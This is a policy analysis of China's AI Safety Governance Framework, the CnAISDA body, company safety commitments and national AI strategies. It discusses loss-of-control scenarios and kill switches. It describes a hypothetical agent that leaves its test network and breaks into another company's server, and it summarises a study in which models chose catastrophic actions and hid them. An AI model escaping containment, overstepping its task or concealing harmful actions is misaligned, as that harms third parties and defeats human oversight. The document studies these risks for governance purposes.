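The preface to version 2.0 says that AI had advanced "beyond expectation" in a year. It cites reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and small, capable open models that many more people could afford to run. Chinese developers had released many of these open models, with general support from the government.

Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. It warns that a flaw in a base model can spread to every product that other developers build on it, and that criminals can retrain an open model for their own purposes. The matching countermeasure, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying, says only that assessment of how flaws spread from foundation and open-source models "should be strengthened".

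The countermeasure also does not address the second risk, because checking a base model for flaws does not stop a criminal from retraining a sound one. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer update the model, watch how people use it or switch it off. A stricter countermeasure would have had to address the decision to publish the weights, a practice the government supports.

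On weapons, the two versions differ mainly in wording and detail. Version 1.0 warned that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It listed this under misuse of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Version 2.0 calls the danger "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" and explains how it arises. Models learn basic weapons science from their huge and varied training text. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and passes them to the model, can then supply what is missing.

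The new heading covers what Western governments call CBRN risk, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although the Chinese shorthand 核生化导 includes missiles instead of radiological weapons. The heading also moves the subject from misuse to loss of control, which shifts the problem from bad users to a failure of the authorities. The control that would be lost is the state's, since the Chinese text describes existing *guankong* (管控) systems ceasing to work. *Guankong* combines the words for managing and controlling, and officials use it for such things as export licences and restrictions on dangerous materials.

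The main technical remedy, keeping sensitive data on these weapons out of training, would make a model less useful to a terrorist who had only the model to work with. It would do less against the second half of the danger as described, because a system that can look up documents does not need to have learned them in training. To address that, developers would also have to restrict what the system can search, or block dangerous questions and answers. The "safety guardrails" in version 2.0, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, could do some of this. But version 2.0 defines guardrails broadly, and the same filter can block instructions for making a toxin or remarks about the Party.

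### When the machine is the problem

Version 2.0 describes a loss of human command in which a future AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power, and compete with humanity for control. Most of this was already in version 1.0, but the sudden leap is new.

The Chinese heading for the passage puts "self-awareness" in quotation marks, as if the drafters were not fully committed to the idea, while the English heading does not. The Chinese sentence also begins with "cannot be ruled out" (不排除), where the English has "may". The differences in meaning are small, but the English makes the drafters sound slightly more confident in the scenario than the Chinese does.

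The English version of the new principle has a more serious problem. The Chinese calls on people to guard strictly against "loss-of-control risks" (失控风险) that threaten the survival and development of humanity. The English, as Tsinghua CISS quotes it, has "uncontrolled risks", which could mean any danger that nobody has dealt with. A search of the English text for "loss of control" would miss this sentence, where the phrase matters most. Another passage in the English calls for preventing incidents "where AI loses control", though in the Chinese it is people who lose control of AI.

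One measure sounds stricter in English than in Chinese. In the Chinese text, developers "regularly conduct tests" (定期进行测试) to judge whether a model might pose a risk of loss of control, while in the English they "will be required" to do so. The Chinese wording is more accurate because version 2.0 is not binding.

The same measure also mixes two senses of "loss of control". Its heading refers to a joint response to loss-of-control risks, but the text begins with controls on the final uses of AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile settings, to prevent abuse. It then turns to principles for trustworthy AI and tests of the model. A foreign government that agreed to "cooperate on loss of control" based on this text would be agreeing to work on terrorism as well as runaway systems. That might suit both sides, provided they recognised the broader scope.

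An appendix on the fundamental principles of trustworthy AI lists human control first. It says the critical stages of an AI system should have a control system through which "humans retain the final decision-making authority". For example, an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks on its own, might be allowed to prepare a bank transfer but have to wait for an employee to approve it. The difficult part is deciding which stages are critical. The agent can do harm between approvals if too few stages require them, and employees will start to approve everything without reading it if too many do.

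For extreme situations, the document suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control". A circuit breaker automatically stops a system when something crosses a set limit, even if nobody is watching. One-click control lets a person stop or take over the system with a single command, including when something goes wrong that no engineer had foreseen.

Both assume that the operator can still reach the system. In the scenario they are meant to address, an AI copies itself and acquires resources elsewhere, and a switch in the developer's data centre would not stop a copy on someone else's computer. They would be useful earlier, when a system has begun to behave strangely but has not yet copied itself elsewhere, so early detection is at least as important as the switch.

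The Framework does not rank its risks by importance, so it is hard to tell from it how much weight the Chinese government gives to this danger. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology saw the attention to extreme risks as one of the main advances in version 2.0. Others with official ties are less worried. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that one major state-affiliated think tank accepts that people could lose control of artificial general intelligence, but gives the risk medium-to-low priority because it considers this unlikely to happen soon. That view is probably closer to how ministries spend their time, since none of the binding rules up to the end of 2025 was mainly about loss of control.

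### Grading the risk, and turning advice into standards

Version 2.0 is also the first to propose a method for grading risks. It uses three factors:

- the *level of intelligence*, or how capable and autonomous the system is
- the *nature of the application*, since the same model is more dangerous when it helps to run a power grid than when it writes advertisements
- the *scale of the application*, because a mistake that reaches millions of people does more harm than one that reaches a hundred

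The result is one of five levels, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Each sector's regulators are supposed to adapt the method, so a health regulator and a transport regulator could set different thresholds for the same level.

The factors are sensible, but a developer could not grade a model with them alone because the published accounts give no formula for combining them. It is unclear, for example, how to grade a very capable model that only a few researchers use, which would rate high on intelligence and low on scale. Ten days after the release of version 2.0, TC260 began to address this by inviting organisations to help write a national standard on classification and grading. The working title refers to AI *applications*, which suggests that the standard will suit products better than experimental models in a laboratory.

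Standards had followed the first version in the same way. The draft list that TC260 published in January 2025 contained 24 existing and future standards. TC260 had already approved or begun work on standards covering the use of AI in cyberattacks, but those on loss of control, agent safety, and alignment were only planned. A proposed guide to building safety guardrails was meant to address loss of control directly, but Concordia AI could not determine whether anyone was writing it.

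The industry ministry set up a rival AI standards committee in December 2024. In March 2025 the committee published a draft plan that included standards on risk classification, the safety of agents, and making a model's reasoning understandable to people. It hoped to finish them within two to three years. These would be industry standards, which rank below national ones.

Standards on labelling AI-generated content came first, while those on loss of control were still being planned in early 2025. This order may reflect political priorities, since the state cares a great deal about content. Labelling is also much easier to standardise, because an inspector can see whether a video has a label. Researchers in any country would struggle to agree on a test that proves a model will stay under control.

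TC260 has since followed version 2.0 with version 3.0, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered in a brief of 23 September 2026. An earlier brief that month reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and the combination of AI and biology. A new version has come out every September, which suggests that the CAC now uses the Framework to update its advice regularly without passing new rules.

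Binding law has changed more slowly. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to strengthening risk monitoring and "safety supervision" (安全监管) of AI. This is control in the sense of state supervision, and the sentence gives developers no specific duty. The ethics-review regulation of April 2026 does create duties, but it relies on committees to judge projects and does not require a test of whether people can stop a system.

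### Who is the Framework for?

Sheehan and Singer see Chinese regulators and developers as the main audience of version 2.0, but a fair amount of evidence also points to an international purpose. The introduction to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) explains that TC260 wrote version 1.0 to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and to promote consensus among governments. Version 2.0 calls for global rules through the United Nations, the G20, the BRICS group of emerging economies and other bodies. China Daily quoted a CNCERT official who spoke of cross-border governance.

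Some readers abroad have interpreted the text this way. SESEC described version 1.0 as a neutral toolbox that other countries could adapt and as well suited to international adoption. Hong argued that version 2.0 brings China closer to international norms on "trustworthy AI" and on labelling AI-generated content, where he sees similarities with the United States and the European Union.

Even so, Sheehan and Singer are probably right. The Framework has changed what Chinese standards bodies do, but there is no comparable sign that it has affected any foreign government's actions. At the UN in September 2025, China instead promoted an initiative on spreading the use of AI. Geopolitechs expects a similar division of labour, with the CAC handling domestic rules and a new China-led international organisation representing the country abroad.

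Errors in the English text support the same conclusion. Besides the mistakes about loss of control, the warning about weapons knowledge contains the phrase "without insufficient management", which means the opposite of the Chinese. Diplomats who expected foreign governments to negotiate over this text would have checked it more carefully. The English version lets China show that it has a position on these risks, but it is a poor basis for an agreement.

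The Framework addresses a domestic audience, which makes it better evidence of Chinese thinking, but other governments can't treat its advice to Chinese companies as a promise to anyone else.

### An agent that breaks out of its test

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou gives an AI agent a hacking exercise on a closed test network. The agent finds a gap in the network's isolation, reaches the internet, and breaks into another company's server to get the solution to the exercise. Nobody told it to leave the network. Two days later, an engineer notices the traffic and shuts the agent down.

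English-speaking safety researchers would regard this as at least a partial loss of control. Under version 2.0, the answer depends on the passage:

| Wording in version 2.0 | Does the breakout fit? |
|---|---|
| An AI that becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control | Poorly. The agent acquired outside resources on its own, but it did not copy itself or seek power |
| Loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development | No, except as a warning of something worse |
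| Incidents of AI loss of control, which should not occur or grow | Yes. The passage sets no minimum level of harm |
| A human control system at critical stages | Yes. The agent left the network and attacked a server without anyone's approval |

The broad wording covers the breakout, but the most vivid passage does not, because it treats loss of human command as a future problem and connects it with self-awareness. The agent in Hangzhou needed only a goal, some hacking skill and a poorly isolated network to break out. A developer who took that passage as a definition could reasonably report that no loss of human command had occurred.

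Li Qiang, the military law scholar who wrote the Tsinghua paper, found that Chinese literature had no established definition of loss of control for AI. He proposes that a system is out of control if it does not operate according to the objectives that people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. Whether the first condition applies here is debatable, because the agent pursued the goal that the laboratory had set, though by a method that nobody wanted. The second fits well, because for two days the engineers did not know what the agent was doing and so could not stop it.

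The same paper includes a narrower definition from a 2025 white paper on AI agents, under which an agent is out of control when it departs from its set course of behaviour and causes "unpredictable physical consequences". The Hangzhou agent meets only the first condition, because it stole a file but damaged nothing physical. This definition would suit a robot or a self-driving car better than an agent that works entirely online.

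Li also borrows two tests from international law that courts use to decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group's acts. A state has "effective control" if it gave direct orders for the act. It has "overall control" if it pays, trains or equips the group and helps to organise or plan its operations. By analogy, the laboratory lacked effective control because nobody ordered the break-in. But it had built and equipped the agent and set the exercise, so it arguably kept overall control.

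The analogy is useful for liability, because it would stop a developer from escaping blame by saying that the agent acted alone. It is less useful for safety, where engineers want to know whether they can stop a system. A laboratory could have overall control of an agent in the legal sense and still be unable to switch it off.

The grading method might also underrate the case. The agent was capable, but it had no customers and its intended use was a test, so two of the three factors would point to a low grade even though it had just attacked a real company. Version 2.0 gives the laboratory sensible advice for next time, such as logging, regular tests and an automatic cut-off. But because all of it is voluntary, a laboratory that closed the gap and told nobody would not have broken any rule in the Framework.

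## How alignment and frontier risk entered Chinese policy

The Chinese word for alignment is *duiqi* (对齐), literally "lining things up." "Frontier" is *qianyan* (前沿), which Chinese officials have long used for any advanced field of science. Researchers who worked with foreign colleagues brought both terms into the Chinese debate on AI risk, and both entered official documents between 2023 and 2025. The technical methods mostly stayed the same, but the target of alignment and the definition of the frontier changed.

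### The scientists

Some Chinese scientists were writing about these dangers well before ministries did. In 2015 Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor, discussed, mostly hopefully, a machine "superbrain" that might surpass the human brain. In 2021 he and six co-authors published a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They traced the risks to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in the newsletter Logogram, finds that these categories roughly match earlier Western ones, but also finds a good deal of confusion. For example, Huang and his co-authors recommend evolutionary algorithms as a way to give machines human values, and then call this extremely difficult.

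Huang later headed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory whose annual conference has included a forum on AI safety with foreign speakers such as Stuart Russell. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by the American think tank IAPS, describes such international exchange as BAAI's main contribution to safety. Huang has called for investing as much in responding to risks as in development, but BAAI has produced little safety research.

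The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists to agree on joint statements. The conveners included Stuart Russell, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Zhang Ya-Qin and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In their October 2023 statement from Oxford, the participants warned that "uncontrolled frontier AI development" could pose unacceptable risks to humanity. Company representatives and policy experts joined the second meeting, in March 2024. The statements from both meetings covered loss of control and terrorists' use of AI to develop weapons. In Venice in September 2024, the participants called on governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness and to recognise AI safety as a "global public good".

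Researchers at a national laboratory in Beijing soon quoted the Venice statement in a commentary on the first AI Safety Governance Framework, published in a journal that a government cybersecurity body oversees. The Politburo's April 2025 readout also used the phrase "global public good", but for AI rather than AI safety, in a passage about helping developing countries. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the State Council, had signed the Venice statement and led a Chinese paper on the same idea two months earlier, so he is a plausible link between the statement and the readout. But Chinese diplomats call many things public goods, so the Politburo's drafters may have arrived at the phrase without him.

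Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, passes ideas about AI safety between China and other countries. It convenes safety discussions in China and describes Chinese work to foreigners, and its chief executive handed out its 2023 report at the British AI summit. Much of the evidence that Chinese interest in AI safety has grown comes from Concordia AI, which has some reason to emphasise that growth. Its *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced models in the six months to May 2024, up from 6 a month in the seven months before. Alignment was the most common subject.

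The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory did more to turn the vocabulary into tests. Its director, Zhou Bowen, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, which he calls the "AI-45° Law" after the line this would make on a graph. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings that call for extra safeguards, and "red lines" as limits that can stop a model's development or release. A model crosses one red line if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. The laboratory also tested Chinese and foreign models for such risks, using software from the British AI safety institute.

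### Aligned with what?

The earliest known government uses of "alignment" are in local policies. Beijing issued a policy to promote AGI in May 2023, and Shanghai, Guangdong and Anhui issued policies on AGI or large models within about a year. *The State of AI Safety in China* lists alignment among the safety measures in such policies, though it is unclear which city or province used the word first. By May 2024 the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds basic research, was inviting proposals on "value and safety alignment" in a programme worth 3 million yuan (about $400,000).

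The first known use of "alignment" in a text from a standards body is in version 1.0 of the Framework, which TC260 published in September 2024. According to Concordia AI, a researcher at the cybersecurity body that oversees the journal singled out the Framework's provisions on value alignment. Four months later, TC260 published a list of planned standards that included an entry for "safety alignment".

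Expert drafts of an AI law went further on alignment than the government did. Two teams of scholars, one at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and one led by the law professor Zhang Linghan, had published drafts by April 2024. Between them, the drafts included value alignment for AGI, licences for some risky models and a new government agency for AI. Officials from the legislature, the CAC and two ministries attended a meeting on Zhang's draft, so the experts' vocabulary reached people who might write the real law. The Academy's third version, in March 2025, mostly kept its earlier safety provisions. It added whistleblower protection for anyone who reports a deliberately falsified security assessment, which Concordia AI said resembled draft legislation in California.

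In technical work, "alignment" kept its English meaning. A CAICT paper of November 2023 recommended pursuing value alignment through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. Western companies use the same method. In March 2025, researchers linked to Tsinghua University and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute ran 14,400 simulated decisions with 12 models. They found that many of the models chose catastrophic actions without a malicious prompt and then tried to hide them, which is misalignment in Russell's sense.

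The meaning of alignment changed when developers had to specify which values they wanted models to have. The generative AI regulation requires models to uphold core socialist values, and Alibaba describes fine-tuning its models on data adapted to Chinese regulations and culture. A benchmark from the Shanghai laboratory tests for "harmony" as well as ordinary harmlessness. Researchers at Beijing Foreign Studies University built a test of core socialist values in two languages, found the artificial neurons associated with each value, and switched some off to see whether the model's support for that value changed.

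Chinese usage adapts the term "value alignment", but departs from English usage less than it may seem. The English term also leaves open whose values a model should follow, and Western companies also train their models to refuse some of what users want. In China, however, the state supplies the list of values, so a developer can treat alignment as compliance.

A case from early 2026 shows how the two meanings of alignment differ. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. In March the national computer emergency centre, CNCERT, warned that the agent might misunderstand a user's instructions and delete emails and "core production data". An agent that does this is misaligned in the English sense, because it has not done what its user intended. But it has not violated any socialist value, and a test of its political answers would not reveal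 the fault. Regulators restricted the agent at state-owned firms and government agencies on data security grounds.

### What counts as the frontier

The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed in November 2023, is the earliest known government text to use "frontier AI" in its international sense. Domestic writers soon applied "frontier" to other things. After the Central Committee called for AI safety oversight in July 2024, a senior official from Jiangsu province wrote in the *People's Daily* in favour of research on "frontier safety technology", where "frontier" describes the research rather than the most capable models.

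In December 2024, Chinese companies promised to study frontier safety, particularly for agents and "embodied AI", which mostly means robots. Revised commitments in July 2025 refer to the abuse of AI "in frontier fields". That phrase could cover biology or chemistry, and it concerns where people use a system more than how capable the system is. *Qianyan*, the word translated as "frontier", has moved back towards its ordinary Chinese meaning of anything new and advanced.

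China's generative AI rules apply to services that the public can use, whatever the size of the model, while the European Union and California place duties on developers of especially large or capable models. Draft laws written by Chinese experts came closest to the foreign approach. They proposed special oversight for foundation models above a certain size but did not specify the size.

### CnAISDA and its two names

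Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Chinese scientists launched a counterpart more than a year later. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, reconstruct the process from dozens of interviews. Several Chinese panellists publicly supported the idea of a Chinese institute at BAAI's conference in June 2024. Rival groups then put themselves forward, and new institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai. In September Zeng Yi, a Chinese Academy of Sciences professor who led the Beijing institute, showed a slide with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" at the United Nations.

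China was not among the ten members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when it first met, in San Francisco that November, though a few Chinese experts attended some of the meetings as individuals. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) gives several possible reasons for China's absence, including bureaucratic friction in China, exclusion by the organisers, and officials' fear of founding an institute only to see it left out. None has been confirmed, but without an institute China had no obvious body to send.

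CnAISDA made its debut on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. It has eight founding members:

- two universities, Tsinghua and Peking
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- three laboratories: BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two think tanks under the industry ministry: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

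Tsinghua is the centre of the network and provides its address and telephone number. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now works at Tsinghua, has been the network's main public advocate. CCID is a surprising member because it has little record in AI safety, though it coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may provide administrative support, or represent the interests of AI development among members more concerned with safety.

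CnAISDA mainly represents China in talks with foreign institutes. It does not test models itself, although CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory do. The British institute began with £50 million a year and had more than 100 staff. By contrast, CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget of its own or Chinese-language website in October 2025, according to Singer and his co-authors' AI Frontiers article *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* By then an official of the National Development and Reform Commission had publicly confirmed that the government backed CnAISDA, which had been in doubt when it launched.

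CnAISDA has since become more active, mostly as a host. In July 2026 it held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including foreign experts and science officials from embassies. Yao told the meeting that the three main risks were misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), an account by the meeting's co-host, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, says that CnAISDA will also advance research on testing and promote safety standards. People from CnAISDA's member institutions gave the presentations on those subjects.

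The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts "safety" before "development", leaves out "research" and replaces "network" with "association". Singer and colleagues think the order may be deliberate, to emphasise safety to foreigners and development to a domestic audience. They also suggest that "association" may have been chosen to avoid confusion with the international network.

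The word order in the Chinese name is weak evidence of priorities, however, because it follows the party's fixed phrase about development and security, and reversing that phrase at home would have drawn unwanted attention. The English name was also unsettled at first. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) has "development" first in its headline and "safety" first in its last paragraph, while Fu called the body a "network" in an English-language article. The founders probably did want to sound familiar to foreign safety institutes, but they did not control the message carefully.

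### What the companies promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments, which came from an industry alliance that works closely with CAICT. These were modeled on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies from several countries made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. According to AI Frontiers, the Chinese text "closely mirror[s]" the Seoul one, but their main clauses differ in an important way.

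| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess risks across a model's life, before release and, where appropriate, before and during training | Assess models before release and keep testing them, including with simulated attacks and "alignment checks" |
| Limits | Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable | No matching pledge |
| Response | Follow a process fixed in advance, and do not develop or release a model if its risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | Set up ways to manage vulnerabilities and other risks, and fix them promptly |
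| Organisation | Assign responsibilities and sufficient resources | Fund dedicated safety teams |
| Security | Invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders, to protect unreleased model weights | Strengthen the security of data, software and hardware |
| Openness | Publish a safety framework and report on how it works | Increase transparency and allow outside oversight |
| Research | Invest in better ways to assess and reduce risks | Advance frontier safety research, especially on agents and robots |

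Under the Seoul text, a company must set thresholds in advance for what would be too dangerous, and stop if it reaches them. The Chinese text commits companies to finding and fixing problems, as any well-run software company would, but never requires them to give up a model. However, its pledge to fund dedicated safety teams is more specific than the Seoul pledge on resources.

Chinese and foreign companies have both complied poorly with their AI safety commitments. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and two other Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed later. None of the three had published the promised safety framework by December 2025, and Zhang and colleagues report that eight of all twenty signatories had not. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic dropped its published commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

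CAICT asked signatories of the Chinese commitments to send details of their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. It offered OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies as references, so the idea of thresholds reached the companies, though only as advice. No public record shows how many replied. A separate Concordia AI survey found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

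The revised commitments of July 2025, launched at a session that CnAISDA convened, gave slightly more attention to frontier risks and international cooperation. Five new companies signed, but DeepSeek, which had endorsed the first version, did not. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. A company may therefore be doing more testing than it discloses, but outsiders can't tell, which is the problem a commitment to transparency was supposed to solve.

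### AI in emergency plans

The national emergency plan of February 2025 replaced one from 2005 and added AI to the risks that authorities should monitor. TC260 provided details in its guidelines on generative AI emergencies, which it drafted in December 2024 and issued in September 2025. The guidelines define four levels of severity and follow the four phases in China's Emergency Response Law: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. Under the guidelines, providers should monitor their models' inputs and outputs, preferably automatically.

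Zhang and colleagues infer from the plan that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes on the scale of a major natural disaster. The plan's list is weak support for this, because it also includes animal epidemics and unusual movements in financial markets. TC260's guidelines take their ten types of incident from an existing standard for classifying security incidents, and cover incidents such as tampered models and AI-generated cyberattacks. The officials who wrote them seem to have been thinking more of a serious failure of an online service than of a runaway system.

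The paper's proposal is more persuasive than its reading of the plan. A frontier safety policy is a document in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it will test for, the level at which each becomes unacceptable, and what it will do at that level. For example, a developer might decide that if a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it will restrict access until new safeguards work. The developer would write this policy in the prevention phase of China's system and test its models repeatedly in the monitoring phase. In the response phase, it would cut off access to the model or the computers it runs on. In the recovery phase, it would investigate without blaming individuals, so that staff speak honestly.

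The paper proposes that the CAC register a generative AI model only if the company has such a policy and the model passes tests for dangerous abilities, possibly those of the Shanghai laboratory. This would add the missing thresholds to a procedure that companies already go through. However, it would not cover models that a laboratory keeps in-house, and the paper acknowledges that tests work best for dangers people have already thought of.

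The foreign idea of emergency planning also had an existing Chinese counterpart. China has had a unified emergency system since the early 2000s, and Xue Lan had written about reforming it before he signed the Venice statement. TC260's draft appeared three months after the statement, but that timing doesn't show that the statement caused it.

### For foreign readers or Chinese ones?

A sceptic could argue that China uses these terms mainly to get a seat in international meetings. CnAISDA fits this account well, with its English-only website and its foreign guests. The launch document that it presented in Paris allows a closer test, because it exists in both languages:

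| English | Chinese, word for word |
|---|---|
| cooperation on "AI safety and governance" | cooperation on AI development and safety governance (人工智能发展和安全治理) |
| combat "the manipulation of public opinion and disinformation" | combat making and spreading false information (制作与传播虚假信息) |
| "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks | give early warning (进行预警) of such systems |

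The English version emphasizes safety more and sounds more precise, because it uses "threshold", a specific limit, where the Chinese has "early warning". But "catastrophic or existential risks" (灾难性或生存性风险) appears in both versions, so the drafters did not reserve the most alarming idea for foreign readers. Since the document was written for an event in Paris, texts published only in Chinese are a better test of how these terms are used for domestic readers.

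Most of the statements that the Logogram essay quotes are in Chinese, often from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, with no effort to publicise them abroad, so they would not make sense as a performance for foreigners. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, told a Chinese internet conference in 2022 that people had "already lost control" of machines that were still rudimentary. An engineer in a body under the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, wrote that losing control of AI could threaten humanity's existence, although most of the article was about political and military security. The commentary that quoted the Venice statement was also written for Chinese specialists.

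These authors may have other motives. Zhang Bo is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, and some scientists may want to be seen among the world's far-sighted experts. Even so, they introduce the idea to Chinese readers.

The sceptical account fits senior leaders' statements better. Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos in January 2024 about red lines that AI must not cross. Two months later, his annual work report to the legislature promoted AI applications and did not mention AGI or large models. The 2025 report discussed large models but not AI safety. One of its drafters raised safety only at a press conference, in an answer about international governance. Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 are the main exception, though they did not name a specific catastrophe.

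Chinese developers seem to have adopted the terms more than the priorities behind them. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), written after a visit to Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, describes leading laboratories that treat safety as a legal obligation and give little attention to loss of control. People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. He relies on unnamed contacts from one conference, but the unpublished frameworks and test results are consistent with his account. He also found that loss of control was gaining attention in some safety institutions, where the Chinese-language evidence would lead one to expect it.

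## National AI strategies compared: China, the United States, the European Union

National AI strategies are mostly plans for building an industry, and a small part of each covers the dangers of AI. They are still useful for comparison because governments write them for their own ministries and companies, which have to act on them.

China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017. The plan set out the ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030, as the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), known as the AI+ plan, added adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, covers all economic and social policy until 2030.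 DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that it is the first five-year plan since both the current kind of AI and American controls on chip exports appeared.

The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025, and in December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a binding law. Companies can voluntarily sign its code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Comparing a law with strategies makes Europe look more cautious than it is, since the European Commission has also published plans to promote AI, such as the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025.

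### Four questions, six documents

The table gives one phrase from each document to answer each question. The phrases from the five-year plan come from Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) and an English translation of the plan.

| Document | What is the danger? | What or who causes it? | Who or what should deal with it? | What does safety compete with? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
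| China, 2017 plan | 侵犯个人隐私 ("violating personal privacy") | 颠覆性技术 ("disruptive technology") | 行业和企业自律 ("self-discipline by industry and companies") | 大力发展 ("vigorously developing") |
| China, AI+ plan, 2025 | "hallucinations, and algorithmic bias" | "AI application risks" | "government guidance and industry self-discipline" | "broad and deep integration" |
| China, five-year plan, 2026 | "privacy breaches" | "data abuse" | "safety monitoring, risk early warning" | "key core technologies" |
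| US, AI Action Plan, 2025 | "novel national security risks" | "malicious actors" | "in partnership with frontier AI developers" | "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" |
| US, order of December 2025 | "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" | "excessive State regulation" | "AI Litigation Task Force" | "global AI dominance" |
| EU, AI Act, 2024 | harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights" | "high-impact capabilities" | "providers" | "supporting innovation" |

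None of the three Chinese plans lists weapons or loss of human control among the dangers of AI. In 2017 the State Council named changes in employment, pressure on law and social ethics, invasions of privacy, and challenges to the norms of international relations. It told officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on ethics in the long term. By 2025 the listed dangers were technical ones, such as opaque models, hallucinations, and biased algorithms. The only concrete examples of dangers in the five-year plan, according to Concordia AI, are data abuse, deepfakes, and breaches of privacy, though concern about jobs recurs in several sections.

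China's warnings about weapons knowledge and systems escaping human control are in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which has much less authority than the plans officials have to carry out. A provincial official who reads only those plans will therefore think of AI risk as a matter of privacy, wrong answers and jobs. Ministers might tell him more. At a press conference during the March 2026 legislative session, the industry minister said that AI must be "used by, serve, and remain under the control of people."

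American officials worry about different risks. In the AI Action Plan, the White House warned that the most capable systems might help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It also told a federal agency to evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points". *Alignment* here means agreement with a party line, which is close to its meaning for a Chinese developer who has to train a model on socialist values. The agency would count this agreement as a defect, whereas China's 2025 standard for chatbots rewards it.

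The EU's AI Act lists both safety and public security among the things a powerful model might harm. Chinese uses the word *anquan* for both. The code of practice includes loss of control among the risks that companies should assess, and uses the phrase only for humans losing control of a model. Unlike the Chinese Framework, it treats the spread of weapons knowledge as a separate risk.

The documents also differ on who or what is to blame. Chinese planners mostly blame the technology or its uses and seldom name a culprit. The White House blames terrorists, foreign rivals and, in the December 2025 order, American state legislatures. The AI Act attributes the danger to what a model can do, and so makes the company that built it responsible.

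The three strategies give responsibility to different actors. China's AI+ plan puts the National Development and Reform Commission in charge of coordination, under the party's leadership, and asks regulators to improve security assessments and the filing of AI services. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the American AI safety institute, tests models with the companies' agreement, while the Justice Department's task force sues states whose AI laws the administration opposes. EU law requires providers of the most capable models to test them and report serious incidents. Providers can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

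TC260's Framework and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, are both non-binding. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States.

### What safety has to compete with

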